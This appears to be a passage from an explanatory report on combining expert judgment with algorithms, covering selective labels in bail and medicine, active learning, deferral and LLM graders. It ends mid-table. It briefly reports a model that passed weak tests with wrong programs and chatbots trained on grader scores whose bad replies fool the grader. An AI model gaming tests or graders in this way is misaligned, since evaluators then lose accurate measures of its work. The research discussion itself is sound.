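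A judgment can be informative without improving a formula by much. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the bleeding patients, sorting them into seven groups. Adding the doctors' decisions lowered the mean squared error on 724 new patients from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The improvement may have been small partly because the doctors admitted 86% of patients, so their decisions rarely distinguished one patient from another. A doctor may admit two patients while thinking that one has a 20% chance of a bad outcome and the other 90%, so asking for those probabilities would give the formula more information.

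Alur and colleagues also considered rules that, for each group of patients, admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the decision to the doctor. One such rule left the decision to doctors in only one of the seven groups and decided the other 86% of cases automatically. It cut unnecessary admissions from 77% to 54% of the patients who had no bad outcome, but it admitted only 97.4% of those who had one. The doctors admitted 99.7%, and guidelines call for at least 99%. The researchers compared all 2,187 possible rules on the same 724 patients, so the best results are probably partly due to luck.

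## Past human decisions as training labels

The doctors who treated the patients with stomach bleeding were deciding who needed a hospital bed, and researchers later used those decisions as data. Banks, employers and courts also hold large records of past decisions, which are tempting as training data because nobody has to pay for new labels.

But someone making a decision answers a different question from someone labeling a dataset. A crowd worker who labels a loan application "likely to be repaid" answers one question, worded by the dataset's designer. A loan officer who refuses the application may have doubted that the customer would repay, or may have had no money left to lend that month, but the file records only the refusal. A decision also depends on both a prediction and a standard. *Judging facts, judging norms* makes this distinction for courts, which use factual predictions about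 reoffending to reach normative judgments about bail.

A designer can train a model to repeat past decisions, so that it refuses the loans that loan officers would have refused. The model then also copies whatever the officers did wrong. The designer can instead train it to predict an outcome, such as repayment, which a bank sees only for loans it made. The officers' choices then determine which outcomes the model can learn from.

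### Learning to repeat the decision

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 2,000 applications a year for 150 places. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) describes how Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview. The school also hoped it would make the choices more consistent. Franglen analysed how the selectors decided and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. By 1982 it did all the initial selection.

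The program discriminated against women and people from ethnic minorities, as the selectors had. The application form didn't ask about race, so the school inferred it from surnames and places of birth. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls that in 1986, when he was a lecturer at the school, he found an administrator using the program. He asked the administrator to enter one applicant as a white man, and the score was 19. When the administrator entered the same applicant as a non-white woman, the score was 37. Lower scores were better, so the applicant would have been interviewed as a white man but rejected as a non-white woman.

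Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that investigated discrimination. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted the allegations as proven, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *St. George's medical school*.

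Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias. Its designer had judged it by how closely it agreed with the selectors, so a program that copied their prejudice would do well. According to Collier, a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. When the administrator raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential.

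A model of an expert can beat the expert by leaving out random inconsistency, but it keeps any systematic prejudice. It can also change who is harmed by that prejudice. Suppose applicants need 60 marks for an interview, and half the selectors deduct 10 marks for a foreign name. A program fitted to all their scores deducts 5 marks from everyone with such a name. Among these applicants, one who deserves 63 marks and one who deserves 67 each had an even chance of an interview with the selectors. With the program, the first is certain to be rejected and the second is certain to get an interview.

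The school's overall figures did not reveal the problem. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. But these percentages mean little without the corresponding share of applicants, which nobody had recorded. The commission therefore recommended that the application form include a question about race.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

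After someone is charged with a crime, a bail judge decides whether they wait for trial at home or in jail. Many American judges see a risk score before deciding. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of the US population lives in places that use these risk assessment tools. To predict who will miss a court date, a model needs examples of people who did and people who didn't. But only released defendants can miss court, so the training data has no outcomes for those kept in jail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

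The missing outcomes would do little harm if judges detained people at random, but judges respond to things that are not in the file. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files, and 600 of them each have a relative who comes to court to vouch for them. The judges take this into account, but nobody writes it down.

| In court | Defendants | Released | Released and missed court | Would miss court if all were released |
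|---|---|---|---|---|
| A relative vouches | 600 | 540 | 54 (10%) | 60 |
| Nobody vouches | 400 | 100 | 40 (40%) | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 | 94 (15%) | 220 (22%) |

The model can't distinguish the two groups, so it learns that 15% of people with this file miss court. If judges followed its recommendation and released everyone with this file, 22% would miss court. Testing the model on other released defendants with the same file would not reveal the error, because about 15% of them would also miss court and the model would look well calibrated. If judges had mostly detained people who were safer than their files indicated, the estimate would be too high instead.

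If the file did mention the relative, the designer could correct the estimate by weighting the released defendants. Each of the 100 with nobody to vouch for them would count as four people, and each of the other 540 as 1.11. The 94 missed dates would then become 220, the correct total. This works only if the file contains every relevant fact the judges acted on and the judges released at least some defendants of every kind.

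### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Differences between judges can help when the file doesn't record their reasons. In some courts, the judge who hears a case depends mostly on who is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and 18 of those released miss court, while strict judges release 70 and 12 of those miss court.

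To test an algorithm, a researcher takes the 90 people whom the lenient judges released and has the algorithm pick the 20 with the highest predicted risk. If 9 of those 20 missed court, detaining them would have left 70 people free, with 9 missed dates among them. The strict judges also left 70 people free, but with 12 missed dates, so the algorithm's selection was better. The researcher doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because the algorithm detains only people whom a judge released.

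The comparison assumes that judges' caseloads are alike, which would be false if a court gave its most serious cases to its strictest judges. It also assumes that judges affect the outcome only by releasing or detaining people. As Liu and colleagues point out, judges can also set money bail or release someone under supervision. If lenient judges ordered more supervision, their defendants might appear in court more often because of it.

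Another limitation is that the ten people the lenient judges detained stay in jail under every policy tested. The method therefore shows whether the algorithm can improve on strict judges after lenient judges have made the first choice. It does not show what would happen if the algorithm replaced judges altogether.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) extends the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. In the example, releasing 20 more people adds 6 missed dates, so releasing the last ten would add 3, for a total of 21. That is probably too low, because the people even lenient judges detain are likely to be the riskiest. Without assuming a trend, we would know only that the total is between 18 and 28.

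They applied this approach to New York City and estimated that a machine-learning algorithm recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct before trial. The algorithm's training data did not include race. Leaving race out of the St George's program might not have prevented discrimination either, if other details on the form were related to race.

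### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the comparison by leniency in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the best-known study of bail. They had records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released roughly three-quarters of them. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict missed court dates from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. They then sorted judges into five groups by leniency, comparing cases from the same borough, month and day of the week.

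Starting with the defendants released by the most lenient group of judges, the algorithm could match the stricter groups' reductions in missed court dates by detaining only about half as many extra people. The stricter judges had not simply detained the next riskiest defendants. Judges also released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court.

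The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm made all the decisions. Missed court dates fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed dates. The researchers calculated these figures by assuming that detained defendants, if released, would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. The table of 1,000 defendants shows how that assumption can fail. The gains shrank but did not disappear under more pessimistic assumptions. The simulation's estimate of how much the algorithm could improve on judges is therefore less well supported than the finding, from the comparison by leniency, that it could improve on them at all.

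Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it did better than the judges. Much of what made judges depart from their usual policy was therefore probably noise, not useful private information. In a later study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better.

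### When judges care about several outcomes

An algorithm that predicts only missed court dates may look better than a judge because it ignores other things the judge cares about. A judge might release a single parent accused of shoplifting who is likely to miss court, or detain someone who would certainly appear but might attack a witness.

Kleinberg and colleagues replied by checking other outcomes in their simulation. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities in jail. This is a good answer for outcomes the court records. But it can't show that judges were wrong to consider a defendant's job or children, and reducing the racial disparity doesn't ensure that equally risky defendants are treated the same.

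The economist Ashesh Rambachan tested whether accurate predictions could explain judges' decisions under a wide range of priorities. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*, he estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The other judges may make such mistakes too, or may just have different priorities.

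### Recent work on correcting the data

Newer methods make clearer which conclusions depend on assumptions about the missing outcomes. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes work by Ben-Michael and colleagues on evaluating an AI system with data from the human decisions it is meant to improve. They improved on the rough methods already in use and demonstrated their own on a real criminal justice case.

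*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers judges who may have acted on information outside the file. For some measures of error, it gives a range of possible values, like the range of 18 to 28 missed dates. It gives exact estimates only under the assumptions that weighting requires.

When a city borrows a risk model from elsewhere, its defendants may also differ from those in the original data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) corrects for this difference and for past decisions together. It combines weights with a model that predicts the missing outcomes, so the result can still be right if one of the two is wrong. It still assumes that the recorded data account for the past decisions.

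Selective labels can also persist after an organisation starts using a model. If a bank's model wrongly rates market traders as bad risks, the bank refuses them loans and never learns that they would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the case in which a model also changes how people behave, and shows that retraining only on accepted applicants can pursue the wrong objective. To find such errors, the bank could lend to a small random sample of the people its model rejects, but a court could not so easily experiment by releasing defendants it considers dangerous.

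Medicine has long had a version of this problem, called verification bias, because doctors order definitive tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines this bias for models that diagnose heart problems from electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The paper also considers how much information about the disease a model can recover from the recording, which limits how much correcting the labels can help.

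Sometimes the decision makes the outcome impossible to learn. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient they don't expect to recover. The patient dies, and nobody finds out whether they would have woken up. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) warns that training a model on labels from such cases can reproduce doctors' mistakes and create self-fulfilling prophecies. If the model predicts no recovery and doctors therefore withdraw treatment, the death will seem to confirm the prediction.

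*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) keeps the usual accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain. For the others, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. Because experts make these guesses for the dataset, a designer can choose the wording of the question and collect several answers. But no later event can show which expert was right, and experts who trained in hospitals that withdrew treatment too early may all be too pessimistic.

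## Choosing which cases a human must judge

Expert judgments take a lot of time. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI had professionals compare AI systems' work with that of human experts on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and each system needed nine comparisons per task. Done one at a time, the comparisons would take about 2,000 hours of expert work per system. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests AI on executives' decisions, says that a different panel would give different numbers, and that an organisation gradually loses access to its original experts as new models come out.

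Designers therefore ration human judgments. They can reserve them for cases a model would learn most from, for cases a person is likely to judge better than the model, or for checking a sample of another model's judgments.

### Active learning

In active learning, the designer uses a partly trained model to choose which cases people label next. Suppose 1,000 emails are ranked by how many links they contain, and everything above some unknown point is junk. Asking a person about the middle email halves the range in which that point can lie, and repeating this finds the point with ten labels. Labeling ten emails picked at random would leave, on average, about 170 emails whose status is still unknown.

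Real cases have many features and no single cut-off, so the usual procedure is less tidy:

1. People label a small random set of cases, and the designer trains a model on them.
2. The model gives every unlabelled case a probability.
3. People label the cases with probabilities closest to 50%.
4. The designer retrains the model and goes back to step 2 until the money runs out.

Chatbot Arena applies the same principle when it shows voters closely matched chatbots more often.

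The procedure can waste labels on cases that nobody can settle. A filter may give an email a 50% chance of being junk because it has seen few emails like it, and a label then helps. But it may give a shop's newsletter 50% because some people want it and others don't, and more labels will only confirm that. One way to tell these cases apart is to train several models on different parts of the data. Their estimates tend to differ for the unfamiliar email and to all be roughly 50% for the newsletter.

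Active learning also misses mistakes that the model makes confidently. If the filter gives a new kind of scam a 1% chance of being junk, step 3 never sends it to a person. Designers can reduce this risk by using part of the budget for random cases. They need random cases anyway to measure the model's accuracy, because a set of cases chosen for their difficulty makes the model look worse than it is.

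### Learning to defer

Unlike active learning, which uses human effort for training, learning to defer uses it on cases that need an answer now. It sends people the cases where they are expected to do better than the model. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) note in *When Should Humans Step In?* that most research of this kind uses a policy that either accepts the model's prediction or hands the entire decision to a person.

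The model's confidence alone is a poor guide to which cases to give a human. Suppose a hospital has three kinds of scans, 100 of each, and a doctor has time to read only 100 of the 300.

| Kind of scan | Model right | Doctor right | Gain from asking the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98 | 95 | −3 |
| Blurred | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| Patient has a metal implant | 70 | 92 | +22 |

The model and the doctor both do worst on blurred scans. Sending her those scans would give 226 correct answers out of 300, slightly fewer than the 228 the model would get on its own. Sending her the implant scans instead would give 250. The model should defer when the person's chance of being right exceeds its own by enough to justify asking.

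To learn such a rule, the designer needs past cases that each have a person's answer, the model's answer and a reference answer. These records have the selective labels problem if doctors read only the scans that looked suspicious. Estimates made from them also go out of date when the hospital hires new doctors or changes its scanner.

### Answers that a program can check

A program can check some answers without a human judge. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, run new code against a set of tests, or verify each step of a formal proof. Developers use the results to train language models, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Each check takes very little computing, and the system has no model of human preferences to exploit.

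People still choose the problems and write the reference answers and tests, so their mistakes affect the results. A wrong program can pass weak tests, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing two easy tests. Bad reasoning can also lead to a correct final answer.

Most open-ended requests have no such check. Writing a rule-based program to assess chatbots' answers to open-ended questions is extremely challenging, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Older measures that count how many words an answer shares with a reference answer don't work well either, since two good replies to the man with chest pain might have few words in common.

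### Model graders and written principles

For open-ended work, designers often have a model grader judge most of the cases. It can score one reply or pick the better of two. Comparing replies reveals small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Scoring replies individually avoids this growth, but the scores are more likely to shift when the designer changes the grader. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now use graders' verdicts to compare systems, supply training rewards and filter AI-written training data.

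When the verdicts serve as training data, the method is called AI feedback, and developers often guide the AI with written principles. Anthropic introduced a well-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022. A language model first criticises and rewrites its own replies according to principles such as avoiding harmful advice. It then uses the principles to compare pairs of replies, and a preference model learns from these choices as it would from people's. In the original version, people still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness, while the AI supplied those about harm.

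This moves the human work from judging cases to writing principles, which are easier to publish and revise than thousands of individual choices. But the principles still need interpreting. For example, "Choose the less harmful reply" does not settle whether a chatbot should explain the safe dose of a recreational drug. Two human judges might read the principle differently, and their disagreement would alert the designer to the ambiguity, but a single grader is likely to apply one reading to every case.

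### How well graders agree with experts

Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader based on GPT-5 to imitate the experts in GDPval. A verdict for the AI system's work counts as 1, a verdict for the human's work as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and the agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them. The grader's average agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% among the experts.

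Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so the gap of five percentage points is larger than it looks. Above that baseline, the grader agreed with the experts about three-quarters as much as they agreed with each other. Even this may overstate how well the grader did, because agreement was highest for the weaker systems, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. As on HealthBench, a grader that always gave the more common verdict would often agree with the experts.

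Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, some because the automated grader had no internet access or could run only Python. They made the grader public but do not consider it a full substitute for comparison by experts, which they still recommend.

GPT-4.1 did better on HealthBench, where it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. One likely reason is that a HealthBench grader decides whether a reply meets a single written criterion, while a GDPval judge has to weigh accuracy, layout and style at once.

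Agreement can also vary widely between labels within one task, which a single average could hide. For *BiasTrace* (2026), two people labelled 100 examples of language models' written reasoning and agreed strongly with each other. The grader's agreement with them (kappa) was 0.64 to 0.84 for labels such as assumptions about a group, but only 0.30 to 0.46 for two others, including whether the model had acknowledged a bias. The researchers dropped two more labels for which the grader's agreement was consistently below 0.3.

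LLM graders seem especially unreliable when they have to reject work. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), a grader that scored conference papers directly caught only 0.5% of the weak ones. Ranking the papers through comparisons caught 61.4% but also rejected 53.8% of the strong papers, and its kappa of 0.076 was barely better than chance. Grading cost about a quarter of a cent per paper. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* found that a model raised many of the same problems as experts in its written reviews, but its ratings were more generous and its stated uncertainty was too narrow by comparison. A designer might therefore find such a model's criticisms more useful than its scores.

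### Length, position and self-preference

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists three known biases of LLM graders, which tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers.

Position bias is the easiest to deal with. The designer runs each comparison twice, reversing the order of the replies the second time, and records a tie if the grader picks the reply shown first both times. The designer can adjust for length in the same way as chatbot leaderboards do.

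Self-preference is harder to measure because a model's own answers might really be better. In GDPval, the GPT-5 grader agreed less with experts when judging capable OpenAI models. Experts also agree less with one another about capable systems, but the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with one another on other companies' models, which suggests some self-preference. Using a grader from a different developer helps, though models trained on similar data may favor similar answers.

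Human judges share some of these biases, and the same paper notes that they may also miss misinformation or defer to apparent authority. A grader trained on their answers learns the same faults, and measuring how often it agrees with the judges will not reveal them.

### Correcting a grader with a human sample

A grader that makes mistakes can still give an accurate total if people check a random sample of its work. Suppose a grader approves 80% of a chatbot's 10,000 replies. People independently judge 500 of them, drawn at random, and approve 70%. The grader approved 78% of the same 500, so it was 8 points too generous. The corrected estimate is

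80% − (78% − 70%) = 72%

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). The formula comes from survey sampling. The estimate is 2 points higher than the human figure because the grader approved slightly fewer replies in the sample than overall, which suggests the sample happened to contain slightly worse replies.

Random sampling gives every reply the same chance of being checked, so the grader's average error in the sample is an unbiased estimate of its average error on all the replies, however bad the grader is. With a reasonably large sample, 95% confidence intervals calculated this way will contain the true share about 95% of the time. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirmed this property and found that an earlier correction method had it only under very strong assumptions.

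The "true share" here is the share these judges would have approved if they had read everything. The method can't correct the judges' own mistakes, and it doesn't show which of the other 9,500 verdicts are wrong. It also stops working if people check only the replies that look doubtful, unless the designer reweights them, as Chatbot Arena does with its votes.

The correction is useful only if the grader is good enough. With so many graded replies, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the sample, and the margin of error is about

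1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 500)

where a difference is the grader's verdict minus the person's. In the example, the result depends on how often the two disagree about individual replies.

| Method | Grader's agreement with people | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 human judgments alone | – | ±4.0 points |
| Corrected grader, good | 86% | ±3.2 points |
| Corrected grader, poor | 72% | ±4.6 points |

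With the good grader, 500 human judgments are about as informative as 790 without it. The estimate is worse with the poor grader than with human judgments alone. The break-even point is about 78% agreement.

*PPI++* (2023), by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, improves the method by adjusting how much the grader counts, which avoids this loss. It starts from the human figure of 70% and adds a fraction of the 2-point difference between the grader's approval rate overall and its rate in the sample. The best fraction is about 0.7 for the good grader, which gives 71.4%, and 0.3 for the poor one, which gives 70.6%.

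### When the graded system changes

The 8-point correction depends on the old chatbot's mix of good and bad replies, so the company may need to collect another 500 judgments after it updates the chatbot. In its sample, the good grader approved 96% of the replies that people approved and 37% of those they rejected. If the update increases the share of bad replies, the grader will overestimate approval by more than 8 points, even if it judges each kind of reply exactly as before.

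Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the score with these two rates, as in the CleanRM example:

true share = (grader's approval rate − 37%) / (96% − 37%)

This formula handles a change in the mixture, but it fails if the new chatbot's bad replies are also more convincing, which may happen if the company has trained it on the grader's scores. The table shows both cases, assuming that people would approve only half of the new replies.

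| Share of bad replies that the grader approves | Grader's raw score | Subtracting 8 points | Using the old rates | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still 37% | 66% | 58% | 50% | 50% |
| Rises to 60% | 78% | 70% | 70% | 50% |

In the second row, both corrections would give the company a quality estimate of about 70%, although quality had fallen from about 72% to 50%.

Using the rates also requires a more accurate grader. If half the replies are good and the grader is equally accurate on good and bad ones, it must be right about 85% of the time to beat the same number of human judgments alone, compared with 75% for the simple subtraction. On votes from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough for this correction to beat human judgments alone, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons,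 the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

A grader's error rates can differ sharply between the systems it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two models grade exam answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Each grader's score was the share of right answers it approved minus the share of wrong answers it approved, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. On biology questions, the grader Gemma 4 scored 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. Mistral Large, a grader from another company, showed the same pattern (0.09 and 0.38), so self-preference alone is unlikely to explain the gap. On maths, Gemma 4's two scores were nearly equal.

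Lee and colleagues' formula divides by this difference, so a low value magnifies any mismatch. A value of 0.1 multiplies the error by ten. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The safest remedy is to collect a new random sample of human judgments for every version of the system, but this reduces the savings from using the grader.

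### Asking for part of a judgment

People need not judge a whole case. Tan and colleagues studied conference peer review, in which a reviewer's overall score depends on matters such as originality and clarity. They divided a review into ten aspects, had a language model score each paper on all ten, and asked which aspects were worth a human opinion as well. In their linear model, the value of asking about an aspect is roughly

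(its weight in the overall score)² × (variance of the human opinion that the AI scores can't predict)

If clarity has a weight of 2 but a leftover variance of only 0.1, asking about it is worth 0.4. Asking about originality, with a weight of 1 and a leftover variance of 1, is worth 1. Clarity matters more to the score, but the AI already predicts most of what a person would say about it, so the human should be asked about originality.

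They tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. The target was each paper's average reviewer score, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| What the prediction used (GPT-5-mini) | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| The AI's own overall score | 1.87 |
| A regression on the AI's aspect scores | about 0.70 |
| AI scores plus three human aspects | 0.475 |
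| All ten human aspects, without the AI | 0.481 |

The AI alone recommended accepting all but 80 of the 2,246 papers that had been rejected. With human opinions on three aspects, the prediction was as accurate as with all ten. The choice of aspects mattered, since picking two or three at random made the average error 0.08 to 0.17 points larger. Asking people about the aspects where the AI seemed most likely to disagree with them also worked badly, probably because many of those disagreements had little effect on the overall score.

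The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. A conference could therefore get the same benefit from a fixed list, without a model that chooses aspects for each paper. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) studies how to collect evidence for choosing between two procedures. It similarly found that picking each next item freely gave only modest savings over the better of two simple fixed orders.

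The savings in reviewers' time are unproven, because no reviewer took part in the experiment. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved, since a reviewer has to read the paper however few questions follow. A language model extracted the human opinions from old reviews, which also supplied the scores to be predicted. When the opinions came from one reviewer and the scores from the others, opinions on two aspects still captured 86–94% of the improvement available from all ten, compared with 92–96% in the main test. The main result also averaged the opinions of three or four reviewers per paper. With a single reviewer, opinions on two aspects plus the AI scores gave errors of 0.63 to 0.71, still slightly lower than the errors from that reviewer's ten opinions alone.

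Showing reviewers the AI's assessment could reduce the benefit. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* argues that two reviewers who see the same assessment may both repeat its mistakes and overlook what it overlooked, so a journal may learn more by giving it to only one of them. Tan and colleagues recommend collecting the human opinion before showing the AI's reasons.

Their rule never chose ethics, which only 2–4% of the reviews discussed. An aspect that rarely matters adds little to average accuracy, but a reviewer who overlooks a dangerous experiment could do serious harm. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that the conference fix some aspects in advance for people to check every time. Doing this for ethics added one question per paper and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions.

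## When the human should supply an input and when the decision

Tan and colleagues recommend collecting a reviewer's opinion before showing the AI's reasons. Their recommendation doesn't address who should decide when the reviewer and the AI disagree. In an adviser design, the person decides after seeing the AI's answer, whereas in an input design a rule decides and the person may never learn the AI's answer.

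*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advice with an input design called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer and breaks the tie.

The comparison used ten datasets from earlier experiments, with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. Each dataset had answers from people with and without AI advice. The tree was more accurate than people with advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the datasets were pooled, it was more accurate by 4.45 points. In four of them, the difference was small or uncertain enough that it could have been zero.

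### How accurate the tree should be

Suppose each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability *ha*.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tiebreaker is right, with probability *h*(1 − *a*)*h*.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the tiebreaker is right, with probability (1 − *h*)*ah*.

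These add up to

*h*² + 2*ah*(1 − *h*).

If the AI is exactly as accurate as the people, this is the accuracy of a majority vote among three people. The tree beats a single person whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Beating the AI is harder. Rearranging the formula shows that the tree does so only if

(*h*/(1 − *h*))² > *a*/(1 − *a*),

which means that the square of a person's odds of being right must exceed the AI's odds.

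The AI systems in the ten datasets were right 77% of the time, which is odds of about 3.3 to 1. People who are right 70% of the time have odds of 2.3 to 1. The square of that is 5.4, which is higher than 3.3, so the tree should beat the AI, with an accuracy of 81% according to the formula. People who are right 51% of the time have odds barely above 1 to 1, so the tree would be right only 64% of the time and following the AI would be better. The tree and the AI should be about equally accurate when people are right about 65% of the time.

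The same condition limits how long the tree remains useful as AI improves. If people are right 70% of the time, the AI alone is more accurate than the tree once it is right more than about 84% of the time, and that threshold rises to almost 99% if people are right 90% of the time.

Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic, because a blurred photograph is hard for everyone. An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), covers the case where errors overlap. If people and the AI make nearly the same mistakes, the tree can't beat both the AI and a majority vote of three people. But people's mistakes tend to resemble other people's more than an AI's, so replacing one of three human voters with an AI can help even if the AI is slightly less accurate than the person it replaces. In six datasets, the tree was up to 10 points more accurate than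 the three-person vote and used 28–44% fewer human judgments.

### Why people with advice did worse

The two designs differ only when the first person and the AI disagree, which happened in about a third of cases. The table shows how often each design reached the right answer in those cases.

| | AI right, first person wrong (21% of cases) | AI wrong, first person right (13% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
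| Person who sees the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Tiebreaker in the tree | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right, so they were protected from bad advice but ignored most of the good advice. In 100 cases, the tree gains about eight right answers in the first column and loses about four in the second. The net gain of three or four is close to the 4.45 points that Berger and colleagues estimated from all the cases.

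They also describe taking advice as a problem of signal detection, in which the person has to tell right advice from wrong. The usual measure is

*d*′ = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted),

where *z* converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepted right and wrong advice equally often would score 0, and someone who accepted 84% of the right advice and 16% of the wrong would score 2. The averages in the table, 34% and 20%, give a score of only about 0.4.

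The tree avoids this problem because nobody has to judge the AI. With people right 70% of the time and the AI 77%, these acceptance rates would make people with advice right about 75% of the time if errors were independent, compared with 81% for the tree. To match the tree, people would have to accept 63% of the right advice while still rejecting 80% of the wrong advice.

Explaining the advice didn't reliably help them do that. Four of the datasets included AI systems that gave reasons, for instance by highlighting the words that had most influenced a prediction. The tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 such comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Unaided, they were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so having a human break ties was little better than choosing at random.

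Whether the tree beats advice depends on how accurate the tiebreaker is. In five datasets, Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. With a tiebreaker from the top third, the tree beat advice by 17 points when the first person came from the bottom third, and by 5.6 points when the first person also came from the top. With a tiebreaker from the bottom third, the tree did 1 to 3 points worse than advice. A hospital could therefore have trainees read every scan and ask a senior doctor only about the disagreements.

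### Limits of the comparison

These experiments simulated confirmation trees by combining, in every possible pair, answers that people had given on their own, so nobody worked in a real one. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed and might take more care as a result, while a first judge who knew that an AI was checking every answer might be less careful.

The tree also uses more labour. It needed a second person in 20–49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so the comparison is between one person with advice and an average of 1.2 to 1.5 people without it. In the pooled figures, each extra right answer required between seven and eight second opinions. That is probably worthwhile when the extra answer catches a missed melanoma, but not when it corrects a beer review that someone misread as positive.

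A more serious limit is that when the AI was wrong, the tree was 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. Tiebreakers rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time, apparently because the cases the AI got wrong were often hard for people too. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. If the rates in the table stayed the same, advice would become the better design once the AI was right in fewer than about 47% of disagreements, as might happen if a hospital bought a scanner whose images the AI had not been trained on.

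### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure of

Unlike those two designs, selective automation lets the AI decide alone when it is confident and leaves the other cases to people. It resembles learning to defer, but the designer also has to predict how people will respond to what the AI tells them.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied this with fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia as true or false. Each statement came with the language model GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had calibrated. Participants could search the web and earned a bonus for each right answer.

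A calibrated estimate shows how accurate someone would be if they simply followed the AI. If the estimate is 81%, answering "true" is right 81% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues used the results to estimate how accurate people are at each level of the AI's estimate.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | Accuracy of people who see the estimate |
|---|---|---|
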